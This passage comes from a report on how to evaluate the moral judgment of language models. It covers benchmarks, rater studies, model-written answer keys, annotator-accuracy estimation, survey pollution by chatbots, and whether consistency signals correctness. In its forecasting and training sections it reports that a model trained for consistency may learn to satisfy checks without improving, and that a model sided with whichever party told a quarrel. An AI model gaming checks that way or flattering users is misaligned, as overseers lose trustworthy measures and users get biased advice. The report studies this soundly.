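The standard can also be a written principle. *MoReBench* has a separate set of 150 dilemmas for which experts wrote rubrics within one of five moral theories, and the models had to reason as that theory requires. The models averaged about 66% for Kant's ethics, 65% for Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. A high score shows that a model can apply the theory. A model could score highly on all five while reaching incompatible verdicts, because each score depends on a different theory.

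The same holds for a developer's own principles. Anthropic, for example, publishes a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values its Claude models should have. Suppose one developer's document forbids revealing a patient's illness against his wishes, and another's permits it when a relative's health is in danger. If the brother may have inherited the illness, a model that tells Maria to speak violates the first document and complies with the second. High compliance matters to the developer and to users who want to know how the model will behave, but it is evidence of moral correctness only to the extent that someone has successfully defended the principles.

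Letting users supply the values doesn't remove the need for a moral standard. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which a model works out what abstract values such as loyalty require in a situation, then checks the likely consequences of each possible action against those requirements. A researcher can score both steps without endorsing the values. But some values are unacceptable, such as a wish to maximise other people's suffering, and Galatolo and colleagues concede that anyone who decides which values are acceptable is taking a moral position.

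### Performance and competence

Evaluators can use any of these references to score what a model writes, but the model may still produce a good answer by imitation. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence, their term for giving good answers for the right reasons. The proposals are described in UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Joshua May, one of the researchers, teaches philosophy.

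A hospital needs some reason to expect good answers in untested cases before it lets a model help allocate organs for transplant. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. A model that has learned which answers people like could do well on familiar dilemmas and fail on an unfamiliar one.

They therefore want questions that no model could have seen in training, written so that models can't succeed by guessing the expected answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship. They also want evaluators to repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A competent model should change its verdict only when a morally relevant detail changes, so a further test varies both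 relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

Unlike the rewording test, the party test needs a moral judgment about which details matter, though this judgment is easy to defend. On questions where cultures differ, Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test will be enough and suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

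Passing the party test would still be indirect evidence, because a model might have learned from its training text that surprise parties excuse lies. Passing tests with many unfamiliar combinations of details would make that explanation less likely. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He objects to talk of "moral expertise" because it presumes an ability that nobody yet has a test for.

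### When readers prefer the model's advice

The talk of expertise comes partly from studies in which people rate moral advice. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*.

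The word "perceived" in the title is accurate. If the researchers had shown the same advice to hospital chaplains, and the chaplains had preferred the columnist, the ratings would have been different but the advice would have been just as good or bad. A rating therefore measures how a text affects certain readers. They may prefer it because its reasoning is better, or because it is fluent, reassuring or close to what they already believed, and the average rating doesn't show which.

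Another rating study shows how much the result can depend on the cases. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had 590 people compare six models' moral analyses of 12 published stories with analyses by ordinary people. The human answer for each story was the best of four to six. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five questions about quality. GPT-4o's estimated advantage at picking out the relevant features implies that raters would choose its answer over the human one on that question about 58% of the time. But when the researchers wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. The models in both studies are now old, but the reversal is a reason not to treat raters' preferences on tidy cases as a general ranking of moral skill.

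People's preferences would be better evidence of quality if we knew that the raters could recognise it. A researcher could test this by checking whether raters prefer essays that experts deliberately wrote well to ones written deliberately badly, like those *MoReBench* used to check its rubrics. If they did, their ratings of a model's advice would be more credible, though the test would depend on the experts' standard. Ratings are also worth collecting because people are more likely to follow a model's advice if they trust it, whether or not it is good.

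### Can a moral benchmark have a ground truth?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark of moral correctness. They begin with the common practice of scoring models on moral dilemmas. The best known dilemma is the trolley problem, and the runaway boxcar in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment is a version of it. Some utilitarians would both switch the track and push the man, for a net saving of four lives. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because that uses the man as a mere means. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so the cases have no right answer by design, and anyone who writes an answer key for them misunderstands their purpose.

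LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper argument is that a benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with. Anyone who builds one for ethics therefore assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that all such claims are false, because nothing in the world corresponds to them. LaCroix and Luccioni don't claim that these views are right, only that researchers can't assume they are false. They add that real life produces endless rare situations that no dataset covers, so a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because the word "values" prompts people to ask whose values they are.

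The objection works against an answer key for trolley problems, but "impossible" is too strong for moral evaluation as a whole. Not every moral question is a dilemma, and the case of the nurse who sells a diagnosis isn't one. Rare situations limit how far we can generalize from a score, as they do for a driving test, but they don't make the score meaningless. The argument about moral facts also depends on the assumption that a standard must report facts to be usable. An emotivist can still condemn the nurse, give reasons and expect other people to respond to them. Similarly, teachers mark essays on questions with no single correct answer, and they can defend a fail without a theory of truth in literature.

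Snoswell and colleagues rely on this kind of standard when they ask whether a verdict falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement, one of their four marks of a reasonable agent. In an invented test, two models rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and a panel has defended a range of acceptable ratings for each act:

| Act | Acceptable range | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria tells the brother, who may have inherited the illness | 1–7 | 2 | 7 |
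| A nurse sells a patient's diagnosis to a newspaper | 8–10 | 9 | 4 |

The models disagree by five points in each case, but only Model B's rating of the sale counts as a mistake. To establish that, the panel needs an argument that no reasonable person could rate the sale at 4, but it doesn't need to know exactly how wrong either act is. A high score on a large test of this kind would mean that a model avoids verdicts the panel can show to be unreasonable, but it wouldn't show which of two acceptable verdicts is better.

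Someone still has to set the range, and that is a moral decision. Galatolo and colleagues say the same of excluding a user's values. In 1958, a panel that reflected majority opinion would have accepted condemnation of interracial marriage as reasonable. Publishing the panel's reasons wouldn't prevent such a mistake, but it would give critics something to refute. A wider range is easier to defend but lets more bad verdicts pass. If the panel accepted any rating from 4 to 10 for the sale, almost nobody would object, but Model B would be scored as having made no mistakes.

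## The case for letting models supply the answer key

It would take a panel a lot of work to set and defend an acceptable range for every case in a large test, whereas a language model could rate thousands of cases in a few hours at little cost. Researchers can let a model write the answer key without claiming that it is wiser than people. They need only claim that its labels are good enough for the purpose, which is sometimes true.

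### Cost and scale

Kilov and colleagues point out that good human evaluations are expensive, slow and hard to repeat whenever new models appear. Thubron reports in *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls* that people usually earn about $1.50 for completing an online survey, while an AI program can complete one for as little as 5 cents. A researcher can also rerun a model with the same instructions more easily than rehire the same people, at least until the provider withdraws the model.

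Model-written labels save the most money when a researcher has to keep writing new test cases. Human verdicts on a fixed set of dilemmas can be used to score any number of models, so the cost per model soon becomes small. But published dilemmas and their answers may end up in models' training data, and a researcher who keeps writing new cases to avoid this has to pay for new human labels each time.

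### AI-written answers in human data

Some online survey takers now have a chatbot answer for them. If models already write many of the verdicts that researchers buy as human judgments, paying human rates for them seems pointless.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted, or tried to, on one page with an open-ended question. Kilov and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, as finding that language models had a hand in up to 45% of survey submissions. The preprint does use similar words, and many of those participants' answers read like a chatbot's, but the 45% would also include someone who copied the question to translate it. For the main study, the researchers blocked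 pasting and added other safeguards, and each check flagged between 0.2% and 4.7% of participants. A few people who passed the checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

Westwood (2025) described an AI survey-taker in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It passed 99.8% of common data-quality checks, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*. This shows how weak the checks are, but not how many survey-takers are programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that the threat is overstated, though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it.

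Two recent studies estimate how common the problem is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same AI checks to people they met in person and to respondents on seven platforms. Of those tested in person, 2.4% failed a check, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on one high-quality platform. The workers used AI on 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of that use. People willing to donate their histories may cheat less than others.

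Contamination on the scale of Mechanical Turk's could distort moral data. When the same seven-platform study asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the checks gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk average was far above the in-person average, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found no single method that reliably removes bogus respondents. Even so, these results are a reason to choose platforms carefully and check the responses, and only a weak reason to switch to a key written entirely by a model. Readers of a model-written key would at least know which model supplied the answers.

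### Estimating accuracy without a key

A better argument for model-written labels is that models do some labelling tasks as well as people. To show this, a researcher must compare both with correct labels, but human annotators often disagree. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a solution to a similar problem in medicine, where several doctors had assessed the same patients and nobody knew which assessments were right. They estimated each doctor's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the doctors.

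A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose three labellers answer yes/no questions, each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If the first two are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

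*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

The three pairs of labellers give three such equations with three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit exactly. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% also fit exactly, because labellers who are usually wrong agree with each other just as often. The researcher has to assume that the labellers do better than chance to choose the first solution.

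The full method allows each labeller to make different mistakes on different kinds of item. It estimates the probability that the true label *z* of an item is *k* as

Pr(*z* = *k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ),

where π*ₖ* is how common label *k* is, *y*ⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the truth is *k*. The method estimates all these quantities together.

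Suppose 20% of texts appeal to fairness. One annotator recognises 90% of these texts but also wrongly marks 20% of the others. A more cautious annotator recognises only 50% and wrongly marks 5%. If the first marks a text as appealing to fairness and the second doesn't, a majority vote is tied. With these rates, however, the weight for "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 and the weight for "no" is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.152, so the probability that the text appeals to fairness is 0.09/0.242, or about 37%.

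### Finding moral language in a text

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used a version of this method to compare models with people. Nearly 700 annotators had supplied more than 250,000 labels for over 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. The task was to judge whether a text expressed each of the five moral concerns used in MORPH-1K (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For example, the sentence "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" expresses fairness.

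Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick answered the same question. The researchers added each model to the pool as an extra annotator and estimated every annotator's error rates, starting from the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. They then ranked annotators by balanced accuracy, which averages how often an annotator recognises a concern that is present and how often the annotator correctly reports that it is absent.

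The models' balanced accuracy on the five concerns ranged from 72% to 91%, while the human averages ranged from 62% to 76%. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were only at the 43rd percentile on fairness in Reddit comments. The Reddit percentiles are coarse because only six people labelled those comments.

The models did well mainly because they missed fewer moral concerns than people did. On average they missed 19% of the concerns that were present, compared with 53% for people, though they also reported a concern in 16% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 10% for people. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models on most of them. One post asked whether the French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of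 the Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked it as moral, but Claude marked it for care, fairness and authority. Care is harder to defend than authority, which fits because the post proposes removing a ruler.

These error rates depend on an estimated truth that the models' own labels helped determine. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, so for many of them a model's label was one of just two. The three models ranked between the 75th and 98th percentiles on the five concerns in these passages, which may be partly because they were compared with their own labels. This is less of a problem for the tweets and Reddit comments, which had more than three human labels each.

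Even a perfect score on this task would not show that a model can judge what is fair. Suppose one person comments that Maria's silence, which she promised the patient, is unfair to the brother, who may need treatment, and another comments that telling him is unfair to the patient, who trusted her. A labeller would be correct to mark both comments as appeals to fairness, and could do so without deciding what Maria should do. The study therefore supports using models to sort texts by moral theme, with some human checking, but not to write verdicts. Skorski and Landowska nevertheless cite a news article whose headline was about whether AI was better than humans on moral questions.

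### When labellers make the same mistakes

A researcher could apply the Dawid–Skene method to verdicts too, even with only models as labellers, but the method assumes that labellers make independent errors, which is hard to defend when all of them are models. If three models learned the same prejudice from the same text, they would agree, and the method would label the prejudiced verdict correct.

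In the study by Machidon and colleagues, leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time. If every pair had agreed at exactly that rate, the simple equations for three labellers would put each model's accuracy at 95%, but the models matched the human majority on only 88 to 89% of the questions. Either the models shared some mistakes, which would inflate the estimate, or the human majority was wrong on some questions, or both.

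Adding people to the pool helps only with the models' mistakes that those people don't share. If the labellers had come from the American public of 1958, the method would have rated supporters of interracial marriage as inaccurate.

### A check on 229 acts

Researchers can also compare a model's labels directly with people's. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 229 acts on a five-level scale. Poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer is a −2, punching a friend in an argument is a −1, returning a lost wallet with the cash is a +1, and suffering severe burns to save a stranger from a fire is a +2. Three people then rated the same acts without seeing the model's labels.

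The model's ratings matched the median human rating on 207 acts (90.4%), and all but one of the other 22 ratings were a single level away. Two people gave the same rating 88.8% of the time. On clear acts like these, the model did about as well as a person, although the comparison slightly favors the model because a median reduces the effect of individual raters' mistakes.

The paper also reports 86.5% agreement with the human majority on which moral concern each act mainly involves, compared with 92.1% agreement between pairs of people. It's unclear whether the 86.5% measures a model's performance, since many of the acts came from published collections, including one based on the same theory of moral concerns.

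The researchers used the model's ratings to build descriptions of people, each combining two acts, and asked ten other models which of two people was morally better. All ten tended to favour someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong over someone with two minor virtues, even when the acts' separate scores had about the same total. The average advantage was 35.0 points on the researchers' scale. When they regrouped the descriptions by the human ratings, the average was 36.9 points, and the advantage remained positive for every model. Someone who doubts the model-written ratings can therefore still accept this result.

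The same paper shows why good labels for single acts don't justify a model-written key for harder judgments. In each of five harder comparisons between descriptions of two people, all ten models favoured the same person. Twenty-five human participants agreed with the models in only 78 of 125 choices (62.4%), which isn't reliably different from an even split. A researcher who used the models' choices as the key would have counted the other 47 as mistakes. On five easier comparisons, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones, participants agreed with the models in 114 of 125 choices.

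Some human checks are less informative. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had a model divide 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of another model's reasoning. They compared a small sample of these labels with those of three annotators and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means the points fell in the same proportions. But labels that ignore the reasoning entirely can also score high on this measure. If an annotator divided the points 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, a labeller that gave every theory 20 points each time would score 0.82.

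### Models in place of participants

A more ambitious proposal is to let models stand in for the people whose judgments a study is about. In support, Dillion and colleagues reported in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023) that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. They thought models might replace participants in some studies and at some stages of research, but urged caution about doing so more widely.

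Grizzard and colleagues replied in *ChatGPT Does Not Replicate Human Moral Judgments* (2025) that a high correlation can hide differences in level. Adding the same amount to every rating, for example, leaves the correlation unchanged. These invented ratings of wrongness, from 0 to 10, show the problem:

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving late to meet a friend | 1 | 4 | 2 |
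| Keeping a banknote found in the street | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Telling the brother about the illness | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Lying about one's age to get a job | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Reading a partner's diary | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| **Correlation with people** | | **1.00** | **0.88** |
| **Average distance from people** | | **3.0** | **0.8** |

Model A's ratings correlate perfectly with people's but are three points too harsh on every act. If a rating above 5 counts as "wrong", people rate only reading the diary as wrong, while Model A also rates the lie about age and telling the brother as wrong. Model B's ratings have a lower correlation but give the same five verdicts as people's. A researcher could use Model A just to learn which acts people consider worse than others, but Model B would be better for writing an answer key.

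Average ratings also hide disagreement. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) adds that the simulations were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), the political scientist James Bisbee showed in 2023 that simulated respondents could reproduce the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans but not the full range of their views.

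Simulated respondents may still be useful before a human study. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests using them to find questionnaire items that work badly, but concludes that they can't replace human samples for estimating how common an answer is or how groups differ.

### How many human labels a model can save

One compromise between human and model labels is to have a model label every question, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the model's errors. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge (the model that supplies the labels) is no more accurate than the model under test, no method of correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

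The reason is clearest with yes/no questions. For each question, the human label shows whether the tested model was right, and the judge's label gives an estimate of this. If ρ is the correlation between the two, a study that would have needed *n* human labels needs at least

*n*(1 − ρ²)

with the judge's help, even if the judge's labels are free and unlimited. When a judge does better than chance but no better than the tested model, ρ² can't exceed ½. The saving is usually smaller, as these invented cases show:

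| Accuracy of tested model | Accuracy of judge | How their mistakes overlap | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Both wrong on 15% of questions | 938 |
| 80% | 80% | Independent | 735 |
| 95% | 95% | Never wrong on the same question | 526 |
| 80% | 95% | Independent | 268 |

In the first case, the judge saves almost no human work because it marks most of the tested model's mistakes as correct. In the last case, the judge is much more accurate than the tested model, so the limit doesn't apply and the saving is large. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were even smaller than the limit allows.

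The result also assumes that the human labels are correct. If they come from a crowd, the corrected score only estimates agreement with that crowd. Without some trusted labels, the researcher can't tell whether the judge is more accurate than the tested model, which determines whether the limit applies.

### Before and after a human check

Suppose one model writes yes/no verdicts for 10,000 dilemmas, and a second model matches 85% of them. Unless humans check the verdicts, the 85% measures only how often the two models agree. Some papers still present model-written verdicts like these as human values.

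Now suppose people judge a random 200 of the dilemmas, and their majority verdict matches the key on 180. The key then agrees with these people about 90% of the time, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But even if the 90% were exact, the second model's agreement with people could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. At best, it departs from the key wherever the key is wrong, so it disagrees with people on only 5% of the dilemmas. At worst, it repeats all the key's errors and makes its own on another 15% of the dilemmas. The worst case is a serious possibility if the models learned from similar text.

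The researcher can narrow the range by comparing the second model directly with people on the same 200 dilemmas. The large key then mainly serves to make the estimate more precise, within the limit that Dorner and colleagues found. The sample should be random, because a check on easy cases is weak evidence about hard ones, and the researcher should report how divided people were. If the key only sorts cases into groups, the researcher can instead repeat the analysis with human labels, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did.

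Checking the model's answer key against majority verdicts doesn't show whether the key is morally correct. Checkers can address that question by applying a moral standard backed by argument, if they may accept both verdicts on a case where the model gave only one.

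## Whether consistency is evidence of correctness

For yes/no questions, we can calculate that a model's consistency score is very weak evidence about its errors unless we know something else about the model. Judging correctness from consistency would be convenient because human checks are slow and people dispute the moral standards that checkers apply.

### The range of possible error rates

Suppose a researcher puts each dilemma to a model in two wordings, and both wordings have the same correct verdict. Let *d* be the share of pairs in which the model's two answers conflict. In a conflicting pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong. In a steady pair, both answers are right or both are wrong. If *w* is the share of all pairs in which both are wrong, the error rate over all the answers is

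*e* = *d*/2 + *w*.

Steady pairs make up 1 − *d* of the total, so *w* lies between 0 and 1 − *d*. Therefore

*d*/2 ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − *d*/2.

In the invented test of 100 dilemmas from the start of this report, the model kept its verdict in 80 pairs, so *d* is 0.2 and the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Each of the 20 conflicting pairs contains one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. If both answers are also wrong in all 80 consistent pairs, the total is 180.

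If a model contradicts itself on a fraction *d* of the pairs, the range of its possible error rates is 1 − *d* wide, so the range widens as the model becomes more consistent. A model that contradicts itself on every pair is wrong exactly half the time, while one that never contradicts itself could be always right or always wrong. Adding more wordings doesn't solve the problem, because a model that splits four to one on five wordings of a dilemma has made either one mistake or four.

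If a researcher reversed every yes-or-no verdict, the consistency score wouldn't change, because the model's verdicts on the two wordings of each dilemma would still agree or conflict as before. But an error rate of 10% would become 90%. The score would also stay the same if the researcher reversed the verdicts on only some dilemmas, as long as they did so for both wordings of each. For 100 dilemmas, there are 2¹⁰⁰ perfectly consistent sets of verdicts, and only one of them is entirely correct.

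The researcher has to add an assumption or some trusted verdicts to narrow the range. One could assume that the model's mistakes on the two wordings are independent. If its accuracy on each wording is *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8, so *p* is about 89% or 11%. The researcher still has to choose between the two. The assumption is also implausible, because whatever leads a model to misjudge a dilemma in one wording will often do so in the other.

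Trusted verdicts on a sample of the dilemmas can narrow the range. Suppose an ethics panel checks a random 20 of the 80 steady dilemmas and finds the model wrong on two. If the same 10% error rate holds for all 80, the steady pairs contain 16 wrong answers. The panel doesn't need to check the 20 conflicting pairs, because each contains exactly one wrong answer. That makes 36 wrong answers out of 200, or 18%. With so few checks the estimate is rough, and the true error rate could plausibly be as high as a third, but consistency alone only places it between 10% and 90%.

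### When both verdicts are acceptable

These calculations and the proof by Fluri and colleagues that a broken rule reveals a mistake both assume that every dilemma has one correct verdict. In the invented test, however, the ethics panel considered only 60 of the 100 dilemmas settled. If either verdict is acceptable on the other 40, the minimum error rate falls from 10% to zero, because all 20 conflicting pairs might be among those 40 and so contain no wrong verdicts.

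If either verdict is acceptable on a share *u* of the dilemmas, the minimum error rate is (*d* − *u*)/2, or zero if *u* is at least *d*. If 10 dilemmas were disputed instead of 40, at least 10 conflicting pairs would contain a mistake, so the minimum would be 5%.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend consistency tests because most complex moral problems have no attainable ground truth, but on those problems a changed verdict may not be a mistake. A changed verdict on a clear case does prove that the model made a mistake, but a researcher could write an answer key for clear cases without much controversy, so the consistency test is less needed.

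Verdicts also seem to change mostly on the disputed cases. Before training, the small Google model studied by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues changed its verdict on 1.2% of clear dilemmas and 14.3% of ambiguous ones when the order of the options was reversed. The formula implies that at least 0.6% of the verdicts on clear dilemmas were wrong. For the ambiguous ones, the minimum would be about 7%, but only if each has a single correct verdict.

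One remedy is to let the model answer that either choice is acceptable, and to count that as the correct answer for a disputed dilemma. A model that says yes to one wording and no to the other has then made two mistakes. The minimum error rate is *d*/2 again, but the maximum rises to 100%, because both answers in a conflicting pair can now be wrong. The remedy also depends on models using the extra answer. The Google model recognised only 16% of the ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous before training and 19% afterwards.

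### Training a model to argue

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to improve a model's moral judgment, on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. They had a larger model extract 185 conflicts of duty from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and write each one in logical notation. A logic program confirmed that in 156 of the conflicts, a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This check excluded conflicts with an easy compromise, but it didn't determine which duty should take priority.

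The smaller model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers each time, then judged every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the comparison as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write the kind of argument that won these comparisons, but nobody told it which duty should prevail in any dilemma.

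The judge's preferences partly matched people's. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. When it preferred the same argument whichever came first, it chose the one people had rated higher 78.5% of the time. But it had no stable preference on a third of the pairs.

After training, the model wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer justifications introduced by "because". The researchers then tested its judgment on material it hadn't trained on:

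| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reversed (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it had not improved on the other measures. One of these, the rate of siding with the narrator, was measured on quarrels that the model judged from both sides. If the model tells a woman that she is right to be angry with her neighbour, then tells the neighbour that he has done nothing wrong, it is backing whoever tells the story. This rate fell, but by too little to count as an improvement.

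Siding with both narrators is a form of inconsistency that a researcher can detect without an answer key. The training therefore more than halved one kind of inconsistency and left another almost unchanged. In a different task, judging the human-rated arguments, it made the model more sensitive to order. The model's preference changed with the arguments' order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A researcher who calls a model "more consistent" has to say which change and which task they mean.

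The framing result depends heavily on which model grades the replies. The figures in the table come from the model grading its own replies. A larger model from the same family graded the same replies and found that 54.3% accepted the user's framing before training and 58.6% afterwards. Acceptance rose under both graders, which is some evidence of a real change, but the levels differ so much that neither figure means much by itself. Accepting a user's framing also isn't always a mistake, since some users describe their problems accurately.

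Only the fables, which come from the 709-fable benchmark MORABLES, have an answer key, and it gives each fable one moral. The fall in accuracy is between 1.5 and 4.8 points, allowing for the margin of error. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe MORABLES as their only benchmark with unambiguous normative correctness, but its key is a limited moral standard because the benchmark mostly tests whether the model understands the lesson a story was meant to teach. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer and refuses to feed the idle grasshopper in winter. Someone who thinks the ant should have shared its food can still see that the story recommends preparing for the future.

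The study is also limited because it trained one small model, ran each version of the training once, and had no people assess the trained model's arguments. The main pattern did recur in two variants of the training, one in which the dilemmas came from a language model instead of novels, and one that also adjusted the model's reasoning before its answer. Both variants made verdicts about as stable under reordering as the main version did, but the resulting models sided with the narrator more often than the main version's model.

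The researchers also made verdicts more stable without any training. When they put four randomly chosen example answers in the prompt, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell to 4.3%. On the advice posts, random examples raised the model's acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%, as graded by the model itself. Since four arbitrary examples can improve stability more than the whole training run, stability under reordering can't be a strong sign of good judgment.

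The results refute the claim that making a model more consistent always makes it judge better. But they come from one model before and after training, so they don't show whether the more consistent of two ordinary models usually judges better.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting is a good way to test whether consistency is related to correctness, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models estimated probabilities for events after their training data ended, using 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that the researchers generated from news articles.

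They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A trader could sell a bet on each party for 60 cents, with a payout of $1 for the winner. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. (The actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets, so the profits are smaller.)

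The researchers used ten checks and correlated each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
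| The probability of A, times that of B if A happens, equals that of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This is good evidence that consistency can indicate correctness. The combined checks correlated with the Brier score slightly more strongly than error rates on a test of general knowledge did, for which the correlations were 0.55 on the questions from prediction websites and 0.38 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the relation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, but this matters little to someone who only wants a sign of quality. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues let a chess program search eight times as many positions, which makes it play better, its inconsistencies became 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

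But how closely consistency is related to accuracy depends on the check. Rewording and reversing a question are the checks most like the usual tests of moral consistency, and on the news questions, consistency on these checks was weakly or negatively related to accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on two non-moral tests. Consistency on the conditional probability check was most closely related to accuracy, perhaps because three separate forecasts are unlikely to fit together unless the model captures reasonably well how the events are related.

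Paleka and colleagues next tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers point out that a forecaster could pass the checks on rewording and opposites by answering 50% to every question. They warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

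So consistency can indicate quality among existing models and stop doing so once developers train for it. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 models have good judgment, and that 45 of the good models and 30 of the bad ones pass a consistency test. These invented numbers give the following results:

| | Good models | Bad models | Chance that a model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 45 | 30 | 60% |
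| Fails the test | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Before the test, each model had a 50% chance of being good. Failing lowers this to 20%, but passing raises it only to 60%, because many bad models pass too. Now suppose developers train all the models on the test until 95% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones pass. A pass then leaves the chance at 50%.

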